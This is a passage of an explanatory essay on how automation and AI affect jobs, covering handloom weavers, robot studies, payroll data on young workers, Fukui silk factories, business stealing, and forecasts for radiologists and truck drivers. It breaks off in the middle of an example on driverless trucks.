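One historian says the decline was slow because weavers refused to give up their independence for better-paid factory work. Acemoglu and Johnson think this was part of the reason but add that the weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, machines already did much of the spinning, and no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived. Across the economy, real wages were flat into the 1820s.

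The power loom probably explains only part of the fall in pay. Weekly pay had already dropped from about 40 shillings to 20 by 1806, when nearly all British cotton cloth still came from handlooms. The 40 shillings is a rough figure, but the timing suggests that pay first fell because so many people had entered an easy trade. The power loom then pushed pay lower and removed any chance of recovery.

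The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that machinery could hurt workers. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that distress among weavers changed his mind, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, but the evidence is circumstantial.

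### Industrial robots

Records from the 1820s cannot show what would have happened to weavers' pay without the power loom. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses better data to study a similar question about industrial robots, which weld, paint, assemble and pack without a human operator. US firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

The researchers estimated how exposed each of 722 US commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) was to robots, based on which industries the zone's people worked in before robots spread and how fast each industry adopted robots. They did this rather than compare places by how many robots they bought, because a region may buy robots for reasons that also affect its jobs, such as a boom at the local car plant. To exclude causes peculiar to the United States, they used the pace of adoption in European countries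 that were ahead in robotics.

If the car industry adds 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a zone with 10 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a zone with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.2. If employment then falls more in high-exposure zones than in low-exposure ones, robots are the likely cause, provided nothing else reduced employment in car towns at the same time.

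One more robot per thousand workers cut the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure. The employment loss is about six jobs per robot. The effect on the whole country is smaller because people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits, which a comparison between zones cannot detect. Including these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and a 0.42 percent fall in wages. The national figures depend on their model of trade between regions, so they are less certain than the local ones.

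The robots installed between 1993 and 2007 eliminated about a third of one percent of the country's jobs, or 3.3 jobs per robot. The losses were concentrated in heavily automated factories, but construction, retail and personal services in the same areas also lost jobs, probably because people who had lost work or pay spent less. No occupation clearly gained jobs.

The method passes several checks. The most exposed zones did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold without Detroit, the most exposed zone. But the size of the effect depends on the period. The fall in the employment share is 0.39 points for 1990 to 2007, 0.25 for 1990 to 2014, and 0.59 for 2000 to 2007. The result is therefore stronger evidence that robots reduced employment than of exactly how many jobs each one eliminated.

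Investment in equipment other than robots, including computers, did not reduce employment or wages and, if anything, was associated with small gains. This supports treating machines that take over tasks separately from machines in general. The robot estimates still combine both kinds of automation, because a robot that lets a plant add a night shift counts the same as one that replaces a welder.

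### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is too recent for a study of that length. The most current evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which follows payroll records to June 2026. The data come from the payroll company ADP and cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms with records for the whole period.

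The researchers divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or assist. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

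Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs less often than before, as did young workers in other jobs. If AI is the cause, this is the same kind of substitution that kept the bus company from hiring more drivers.

The study comes closest to testing substitution directly with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each occupation on how much of its AI use was automated, or handed over to the model, and how much was augmented. They estimated the effect of each kind of use while holding the other, and total use, constant. The table shows the estimated change in employment growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation above average in each kind of use, which is a fairly typical distance between occupations.

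| Age | More automated use | More augmented use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (not significant) | +1.5 (weakly significant) |

Newer usage data give similar results, with a fall of 8.4 points for the youngest group. Rising interest rates or remote work would not obviously hurt young workers most in the jobs where people hand tasks over to AI, so this pattern is better evidence of AI's role than the overall gap. It is still not proof, because automated use can add work that nobody would have paid for, as with the shop's 500 translated product listings. The jobs where people hand tasks over may also have the most routine junior work, which could be shrinking for other reasons.

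Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect, and report three problems with them. The first is that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was already volatile. Relative to the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17 took employment below its 2018 and 2019 level.

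The gap in employment growth between the groups most and least exposed to AI is 18 points, but it shrinks to 9 when the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. But AI may also be hurting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

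The payroll sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed jobs than the country as a whole. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap in the payroll data was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for the United States, even if AI caused all of the gap in the sample.

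### Studies that find little effect

Some economists think the decline started too early for AI to be the cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertised vacancies in exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT came out, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply. Many of these occupations are in finance, information and professional services, which are sensitive to interest rates.

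Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate, from 17.9 points to 17.8. They add that the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. But their measure of sensitivity is weak for this purpose because it comes from years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites a note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which, after allowing for shocks to individual firms, the decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024. A delay of a year or more is about what one would expect if firms needed time to adopt the technology, but it also gives other causes more time to have contributed.

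The most serious evidence against an AI effect comes from Denmark, because researchers there know which workplaces used the technology. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, customer support specialists and journalists. The latest round, in late 2024, drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces, and Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

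Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between people who used AI chatbots and similar people who did not. Two years after ChatGPT came out, they found no effect on either and could rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. Even workers who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains showed no change. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which may be why their recorded hours did not change.

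Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged AI use than in those that did not, so the Danish decline up to 2024 probably had some other cause. This makes it more likely that part of the American decline also had another cause.

The Danish comparison could still miss some effects. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did not encourage it, so the comparison group was using AI too. Firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve. The data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone and before the gap in the American payrolls reached its present size.

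Newer studies from other countries and sources are mixed:

- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively was no different from elsewhere.
- *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a relative decline in US public data too, concentrated among the youngest workers.
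- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

The last result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who cannot get a job as a programmer may take one as a store manager, which keeps the graduate out of the unemployment figures and adds to the growth in less exposed jobs. The harm would then be lower pay or a worse career.

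So far, AI has most clearly replaced workers in freelancing. On online platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent in studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. A freelance translation is a single task, so a client can use software instead of hiring a translator.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Most employees do many tasks, and what happens to them depends on which tasks the machine takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, with inventory clerks, who checked stock and worked out prices. Computers changed both jobs at about the same time, and standard theories would predict similar outcomes for the two groups.

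| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became nearly three times as numerous and worse paid.

Autor and Thompson argue that pay changed because computers took over the easy part of accounting clerks' work and the hard part of stockroom workers' work. Accounting software did the basic bookkeeping and left clerks with problems that need training to solve. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employers had to pay more for it. In the stockroom, handheld scanners and software took over the tracking and price calculations, leaving counting and shelving. Almost anyone could do those tasks,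 so more people entered the job and pay fell.

To test the idea on 303 occupations, the researchers measured expertise by the vocabulary of task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on their own judgment of each job. A description full of rare words that belong to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, probably describes expert work, while common words suggest a task most people could do. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. *Beyond Job Displacement*, a companion essay by Autor and Thompson, reports that when the expertise an occupation requires rises by one standard deviation, its wages rise by 18 percent. Employment tends to move in the opposite direction.

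An occupation that loses tasks overall tends to shrink, whichever tasks they are, because its workers have less to do. Removing expert tasks lets more people qualify for the occupation, but it can raise employment only if this larger supply of workers outweighs the loss of work.

Another possible explanation for accounting clerks is that once computers had made bookkeeping cheap, firms may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as people eventually had all the cloth they wanted in Bessen's account. Autor and Thompson's model assumes demand is elastic enough to rule this out, but they accept it as a plausible alternative. The higher average pay also partly reflects which clerks kept their jobs. If the least skilled clerks lost theirs, the average would rise even if nobody got a raise.

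The expertise account fits the American payroll data on the hiring of beginners. If AI takes over the simpler, well-documented parts of office jobs, the remaining work needs experience, and firms will hire fewer beginners. The account also predicts higher pay for those who stay, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Wages often respond slowly, and the data leave out bonuses and stock, so this prediction remains untested.

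Amazon illustrates both halves of the argument. Its inventory systems took the thinking out of warehouse work, and it grew into the second-largest private employer in the United States. According to Autor and Thompson, it now plans to have robots take over more than half a million warehouse jobs in the coming decades, equal to about a third of the jobs it added between 2000 and 2024. The remaining jobs could become "more technical, higher paid and more scarce", according to a *New York Times* article they quote. The replacement is still mostly a plan. If Amazon carries it out by hiring fewer people as others leave, the losses will fall on future applicants and may be as hard to see as those of young office workers.

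### The economic case for replacing workers

Some economists consider replacing workers a better use of AI than assisting them. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from a US think tank that generally favors new technology, argues that replacement raises productivity more because a replaced worker can do another job, while an AI assistant frees only part of each worker's time. Self-service elevators, for instance, eliminated tens of thousands of operators' jobs, and those people could then do other work.

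Consumers gain through lower prices. The machines that ruined cotton weavers, for example, also made clothing cheap for everyone else. If a firm keeps all its savings as profit, a competitor can undercut it, so the savings eventually reach customers or workers. People who pay less for legal advice have more to spend on restaurant meals or home repairs, which creates jobs in those businesses.

ITIF's argument depends on the replaced workers finding other jobs, and productivity figures cannot show whether they do. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit, and software takes over the work of 12 of them:

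| Replaced workers who find equally productive jobs | Total output | Output per person employed |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 112 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 106 | 1.13 |
| None | 100 | 1.14 |

Output per worker is highest when none of the workers displaced by automation find new jobs, even though the economy is richest when they all do. A rise in output per worker is therefore weak evidence that displaced workers have moved into other work.

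ITIF points out that past automation has not caused lasting national job losses, and that new technologies spread slowly enough for people to adjust. Electricity first lit a home in 1882 but did not reach 90 percent of US homes until the late 1940s. Generative AI has spread faster, with close to half of US workers using it within about three years, although using a chatbot is a much smaller change than rewiring a house. Even if ITIF is right about countries as a whole, automation can still harm particular towns. In the robot study, work did not reappear in or near the towns that lost factory jobs, and some of the gains went to people who lived elsewhere.

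Some work is also worth getting rid of. ITIF expects safer cars to have far fewer accidents, so that most of the 176,000 people in US body shops could build houses or mend roads instead. ITIF's argument is about output, but workers can also benefit directly. Driverless trucks can spare drivers the cold at mines like Yimin, and automatic machines need fewer people on night shifts. How much a worker benefits depends on their next job. Handloom weavers worked at home and set their own hours, while the jobs that came with the power loom meant long, closely supervised days in unhealthy factories.

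## Why one firm's growth can be another firm's job losses

Britain's handloom weavers often lost work to power looms in factories where they had never worked. Economists call it business stealing when a firm that automates grows at the expense of its competitors' sales and jobs. Managers of the growing firm may see only that automation has extended the firm's operating limits.

Suppose a town has two laundries, each with 50 workers who wash 100 tons of linen a week. One buys machines that cut the labor needed per ton by 30 percent, lowers its prices and attracts new customers. It now washes 160 tons with 56 workers, while the other washes 60 tons with 30 workers. The first laundry added six jobs without dismissing anyone, and all 60 of its extra tons count as expansion if we look at that laundry alone. For the town, only 20 of those tons are expansion, because the other 40 moved from the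 second laundry. The town now has 86 laundry jobs instead of 100.

Comparing the two laundries makes the machines look even better, although total employment fell by 14 percent. Employment rose by 12 percent at one and fell by 40 percent at the other, which makes the machines' apparent benefit 52 points. Further job losses at the second laundry would make that apparent benefit larger.

### Silk weaving in Fukui

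Records of individual factories in Fukui, a Japanese prefecture, show both sides of this process. Fukui wove more than half of Japan's habutae, a plain silk cloth, and exported most of it. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) followed 1,317 Fukui factories with at least ten workers from 1904 to 1914. Fukui had almost no power looms in 1905 and more than 7,000 in 1914. New power stations and cheap Japanese-made looms made the switch to power looms affordable.

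The researchers used an event study, which tracks each factory before and after it switched to power. They compared these factories with others in the same town or village that had not switched, so that a local boom or a shortage of weavers would affect both groups. The two groups had changed at similar rates before the switch, which makes the comparison more believable.

The average adopter had about 21 women and three men before it switched. Within two years it employed about 50 percent more men than comparable factories did, or one or two extra men to install and maintain the machinery. The estimate shows no change in the number of women, but it can rule out only a rise or fall of more than about 10 percent. Daily pay rose by about 10 percent for both women and men.

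In a 1911 survey, a power loom wove 1.45 times as much cloth an hour as a handloom, and each weaver ran two power looms instead of one handloom, so output per weaver was 2.9 times as high. Other contemporary sources put the gain at two- to threefold. Daily operating hours stayed at about 11.3, so the extra cloth did not come from running the looms longer. Tending power looms took much of the same dexterity as weaving by hand, which helps explain why factories that adopted them kept their women workers.

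Employers kept most of the gain from power looms. A 1910 survey compared the accounts of an operation with ten handlooms and one with twenty power looms. Weavers earned 1.2 yen per piece on the handlooms and 0.6 yen on the power looms. Labor's share of value added was 55 percent with handlooms and 38 percent with power looms. Kawaguchi and colleagues attribute the small pay rise partly to employers' power over wages, since most of the women came from nearby farming families and had few other employers within reach.

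But across all of Fukui's silk factories, women's employment fell by 20 to 30 percent as power looms spread, and average real pay rose by more than 20 percent. The event study doesn't capture this because it compares only factories that were still open. In an area that went from no power to full power, the number of factories fell by about one, from an average of five. The estimated loss rises to 2.6 factories when the researchers use the opening of four power stations to separate the looms' effect from local booms and slumps.

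The factories that closed tended to pay badly and produce little per worker, so part of the rise in average pay came from losing the worst-paid jobs. Power looms made more uniform cloth, which probably took customers from handloom factories, and new power-loom factories offered wages that handloom owners struggled to match. Kawaguchi and colleagues think that one or two closures in each area explain much of the fall in employment. The closures may explain somewhat less, because handloom factories were smaller, with about 23 workers on average compared with 31 in power-loom factories.

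Even the factory figures leave out most of the lost work, because many weavers worked at home or in small workshops:

| Workers in Fukui silk weaving | 1905 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories with ten or more workers | 9,063 | 8,041 |
| Smaller workshops | 12,828 | 2,398 |
| Home weaving for merchants | 2,140 | 1,495 |
| Total | 24,031 | 11,934 |

More than nine in ten of the lost jobs were outside the factories. Power looms did not cause all of these losses, since weaving had begun moving from homes into factories before they arrived. (Factory employment fell by only 11 percent between these two years, probably because it first rose and because the count includes men.)

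The industry's annual output per worker rose from about 30 pieces to 80 while its workforce halved, so total output still rose by about a third. By the employment formula, sales would have had to grow about 2.7-fold to keep everyone employed.

### Robots and other equipment in Europe

Modern firm studies find the same contrast between adopters and their rivals. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 French manufacturers that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms made up 1 percent of the sample but had 20 percent of manufacturing employment. To measure business stealing, the researchers compared firms in the same main industry whose different product mixes exposed them to different amounts of competition from robot users.

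In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used import records to find 218 Dutch firms that adopted robots between 2009 and 2020, and linked these firms to tax records of individual workers' pay and hours.

*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022) studied French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017 and included industrial equipment of all kinds. A firm may buy machines because its sales are already growing, so the researchers looked at firms' long-standing foreign suppliers. If German machine makers gained market share in the rest of Europe, for example, their machines had probably become better or cheaper. French firms that already bought from them would then have had a reason to invest that was unrelated to their own sales.

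The table shows the estimated changes in employment, which the robot studies measure in hours worked.

| Study | Adopting firms | Domestic competitors | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, French robots | Up 10.9% | Down 2.5% when robot users' share of their markets rises by 10 points | Down 3.2% when adoption rises by 20 points |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, Dutch robots | Up 4.3% | Down 6% for a one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' adoption | No estimate |
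| Aghion and colleagues, French equipment | Up about 3.7% for 10% more equipment | Down slightly | Up about 9% for 10% more equipment |

In all three studies, adopters grow and their domestic competitors shrink. The labor share also falls at adopting firms in all three, by more than 4 percentage points in the two robot studies.

In the French robot estimates, an industry can lose jobs even as the firms that adopt robots hire. Adopters' estimated employment gain falls from 10.9 percent to 3.5 percent when the researchers give larger firms more weight and account for competitors' robots. Adopters employ a fifth of the industry's workers, so their growth adds 0.7 percent to industry employment, while competition from them reduces it by 3.9 percent. These figures leave out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

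The two French studies disagree about the industry total. They cover different years and use different methods, but the most likely reason seems to be that they study different kinds of machine. A robot usually takes over a task from a person, while industrial equipment also includes improved versions of machines firms already had. In the US robot study, too, investment in other equipment did not reduce employment.

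According to the Dutch study by Acemoglu and colleagues, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri found that investment in a broad range of advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers in Finland. The Finnish firms used the technology to make new products, which may compete less directly with what other firms sell. New products can still draw customers from older ones, so we can't infer from these firms' growth how many jobs the economy gained.

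### Robots and AI in more recent studies

A firm that adopts automation can take customers from its rivals only if the machines give it some advantage, and not all machines do. Jeong and Jo (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, found that robots in Korean manufacturing firms mainly displaced workers and did not substantially raise productivity. They describe this as so-so automation, which gives the adopting firm little room to cut prices and expand.

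The evidence on whether AI makes firms grow is thinner than the evidence on robots. Bergeaud and colleagues found no difference in total employment at French firms that used AI intensively, while the software company that He and colleagues followed added developers. Neither result shows what happened to competitors. If the software company won contracts from firms that then stopped hiring, some of its added jobs would otherwise have been at those firms, as with the first laundry's extra workers.

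### Worker, firm, industry and country

In the Dutch records, total hours at firms that adopted automation rose by about 4 percent. The people already working there worked about 2 percent fewer hours, so the growth must have come from new hires.

Hourly pay fell by about 5 percent for routine manual workers and rose by about 3.5 percent for their colleagues. About half of this reflects differences between the people the firms employed. When Acemoglu and colleagues follow the same workers over time, routine manual workers lose about 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and their colleagues gain 1.5 percent. The gap between the two groups within a firm, about 2.3 percent, is statistically significant. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, which may have hidden losses that would appear in a country with weaker job protection.

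Each level of evidence therefore leaves somebody out:

- Records of individual workers show what happened to people who had jobs, but usually miss those whom firms never hired.
- A firm's records miss its competitors' workers, as the Fukui event study missed the factories that closed.
- Industry figures include competitors but miss workers in other industries, who may gain from cheaper goods.
- National figures include all of these people but miss workers abroad.

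Only industry and national figures can show whether people elsewhere in the country lost work. Establishing cause with them is harder, because economists can compare many thousands of firms but only a few hundred industries. Aghion and colleagues, for example, had 257 narrowly defined industries. A good firm study is often the best evidence that a machine had an effect, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs the country gained or lost.

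### When the losses fall in another country

Aghion's team attributes the rise in French industry employment to business stealing across borders. Where imports make up a large share of French purchases, a French firm that cuts its prices takes much of its new business from foreign firms, so French employment can rise. In industries with above-median import competition, 10 percent more equipment went with about 4 percent more jobs. In the other industries, the figure was 1.7 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual firms gained jobs in both groups, as expected under this explanation. The evidence that the groups differ is moderate, since the gap between the estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error.

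One objection to slowing automation because of business stealing is that a country that restricts automation to protect jobs may lose those jobs to foreign competitors. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues argue this in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2021), an earlier version of the research. They also suggest that American results are worse because US firms have a large home market and take business mostly from one another. In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), the same team finds that French areas that invested more in modern equipment gained both jobs and pay, whereas US areas exposed to robots lost both.

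For a single country, the objection is strong. An invented example shows why it is weaker for the world as a whole. Suppose car-seat factories employ 100,000 people worldwide, 20,000 of them in France, and all workers are equally productive. French factories then automate, which cuts the labor in each seat by 20 percent and lets them reduce prices:

| | French jobs | Jobs elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
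| Before automation | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Only France automates; French sales rise by 50%, world sales by 3% | 24,000 | 73,000 | 97,000 |
| Every country automates; world sales rise by 15% | 18,400 | 73,600 | 92,000 |

France gains 4,000 jobs by automating first, while other countries lose 7,000. A study of France would correctly find that automation raised employment there. Once the other countries automate too, France has fewer jobs than at the start, but it would probably lose more if it did not automate while the others did. Buyers get cheaper seats either way, and employment in the industry could rise if world sales grew by more than 25 percent.

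Exporting does not guarantee that a country keeps the jobs, either. Fukui exported most of its habutae, and power looms increased its output, but sales did not grow nearly fast enough to employ the weavers who had made cloth by hand.

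## What each pattern implies for job forecasts

A 1905 forecast that got the 1914 productivity of Fukui's silk weavers right, but held the industry's output fixed, would have predicted a 63 percent fall in jobs. Jobs fell by only about half, because the industry wove more cloth. Many forecasts of how many jobs AI will eliminate also hold output fixed, and they rely on guesses about how much more each worker will produce.

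### From a list of tasks to a number of lost jobs

Forecasters often start with O*NET, a US government database that describes about 18,800 work tasks. Experts or a language model then score each task's exposure. A common rule counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. The forecasters convert the scores into hours saved and subtract those hours from employment.

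Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims adjusters, who spend 40 percent of their time on exposed tasks. If AI halves the time those tasks take, it saves 20 percent of all hours, and the forecast is a loss of 20 jobs. This is right only if the insurer settles the same number of claims as before, uses AI for every task where it could help, and cuts staff instead of giving them other work. A formula makes the assumptions about output and adoption explicit:

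jobs after ÷ jobs before = (output after ÷ output before) × (1 − a × h)

Here h is the share of hours AI would save if the firm used it wherever it could, and a is the fraction of that saving the firm achieves. With h at 0.2 and a at 1, the insurer keeps all its adjusters if it settles 25 percent more claims. If it achieves only half the saving, 11 percent more claims are enough.

Automation that extends operating limits violates the assumption that output is fixed. It also weakens the link between saved hours and lost jobs, because insurance adjusters with time to spare might inspect houses they used to assess by telephone. It does not directly affect adoption, which depends on costs, laws and trust. Forecasts based on lists of existing tasks miss some of the expansion, such as service on a bus route that nobody currently drives.

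Assuming fixed output is roughly right for claims adjusters, because cheaper claims handling does not cause more car crashes. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes insurers using drones to photograph damage. BLS, which publishes the official US job projections, expects AI to estimate the payouts. It projected that employment would fall 4.4 percent for claims adjusters and 9.2 percent for car damage appraisers between 2023 and 2033.

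Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, apply the task method to AI agents that complete whole workflows. They multiply four numbers for each task: its weight in the occupation, how well AI can do it, how much of it an agent can finish without a person, and how widely firms in the region will have adopted agents by a given year. They then add up the results to get the occupation's score. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 percent of the 236 occupations they studied score at least 0.35, their threshold for moderate displacement risk, by 2030.

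These results depend heavily on the adoption estimate. Gupta and Kumar's curves put adoption in 2030 at about 0.91 in the Bay Area and 0.69 in New York. An occupation that scores 0.45 in the Bay Area therefore scores 0.34 in New York and falls below the threshold, although the tasks and the AI are the same.

None of the four numbers measures output or demand. Gupta and Kumar ask whether an occupation's work lies within the AI agents' "operational envelope", but the number of jobs also depends on whether the agents extend the firm's operating limits. They list 17 kinds of new job that agents may create, without subtracting them from the job losses. Forecasters have little basis for estimating new jobs, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations.

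### The same task in 124 countries

The *Global Automation Atlas* accounts for local working conditions rather than assuming that exposure becomes adoption. It uses a language model to classify 18,797 tasks under the typical conditions of each of 124 economies. The share of tasks exposed to automation ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43 percent of tasks count as exposed under US conditions but not under local ones, for example because firms lack machinery or digital records. In 19 of 23 countries, adding the local scores to older measures improved predictions of which firms use AI.

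The Atlas keeps the assumption about output, because it defines exposure by the labor a technology saves. The model rated each task from 0 to 3. A task is level 1, which counts as unexposed, if technology helps with it but does not materially reduce the human labor. Only tasks at levels 2 and 3 get a label of substitution, augmentation or both. The model's instructions allow the augmentation label only where the technology "still reduces human labor input".

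If software marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, as in the Swedish trial, but left the reading time unchanged, the same radiologists would find more cancers, and the Atlas would count the software as level 1. Bus driving would get a single label for the whole country, whether companies ran their driverless minibuses at night or on the morning route.

In every country, the researchers find more tasks open only to substitution than tasks open only to augmentation. This is weak evidence that automation mostly replaces people, because the definition leaves out tools that raise output without saving labor. About half of exposed tasks could also be either substituted or augmented, depending on how firms organize the work. The researchers claim to measure only what is feasible, not adoption, jobs or wages. The count of exposed tasks is also uncertain, because a second model's exposure ratings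 matched the first's only 75 percent of the time.

### Radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a Toronto conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than people within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years have now passed, and the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent, according to an economist interviewed in Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists radiologist employment at 28,700 in 2025, projected to reach 29,600 in 2035, and median pay at $420,860. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

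The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was partly right. By 2017 a model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But training takes five or six years, so hospitals that followed the advice in 2016 would have begun to run out of new radiologists in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

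The first assumption to fail was that exposure to automation would lead to adoption. Mousa explains that most models detect one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they were not trained on. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

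Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. The share is probably higher for radiologists who work from home. If software took over all the reading, hospitals would need 56 percent more scans to keep every radiologist busy, assuming the other work grew in proportion.

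Growth on that scale has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans within a year. In the US, the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors ordered more scans, including whole-body CT scans that they had once kept for exceptional injuries. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

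Digital imaging is better evidence of what expansion can do for jobs than the decade since Hinton's speech. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, but an older population and wider insurance coverage explain part of that, and software has so far taken over little of the reading. Hinton's forecast may therefore turn out to be early rather than wrong, although he has since said he was talking only about image analysis and that radiologists will work with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The article disputes this, but AI did cut reading work by 44 percent in the Swedish trial. If Medicare dropped its rule, the number of radiologists would depend much more on how many extra scans doctors ordered.

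### Long-haul truck drivers

Some forecasters in the 2010s estimated that self-driving trucks would put three million US truck-driving jobs at risk. In a 2022 article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics pointed out that this figure also includes people who drive smaller vehicles and sell goods along their routes. Only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks, and some of them, such as cement truck drivers, do not work on the long highway routes that suit automation best.

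The agency's own forecasters made no adjustment for driverless trucks, because they expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the trucks. Employment of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects a further rise from 2,235,100 in 2024 to 2,324,400 in 2034, as households and businesses buy more goods.

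The growth so far is little evidence of how driverless trucks affect jobs, because hardly any are on the road. Aurora had 25 in July 2026. On the Phoenix route, four of its trucks could do the work of nine drivers. At that rate, 25 could replace about 56 of the country's 2.2 million drivers. The displacement forecasts were wrong about timing, and nobody has yet been able to test their other predictions.

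An invented example shows how much the next decade's forecast depends on two assumptions. Suppose freight grows by 15 percent in ten years, and driverless trucks take over some share of the driving:

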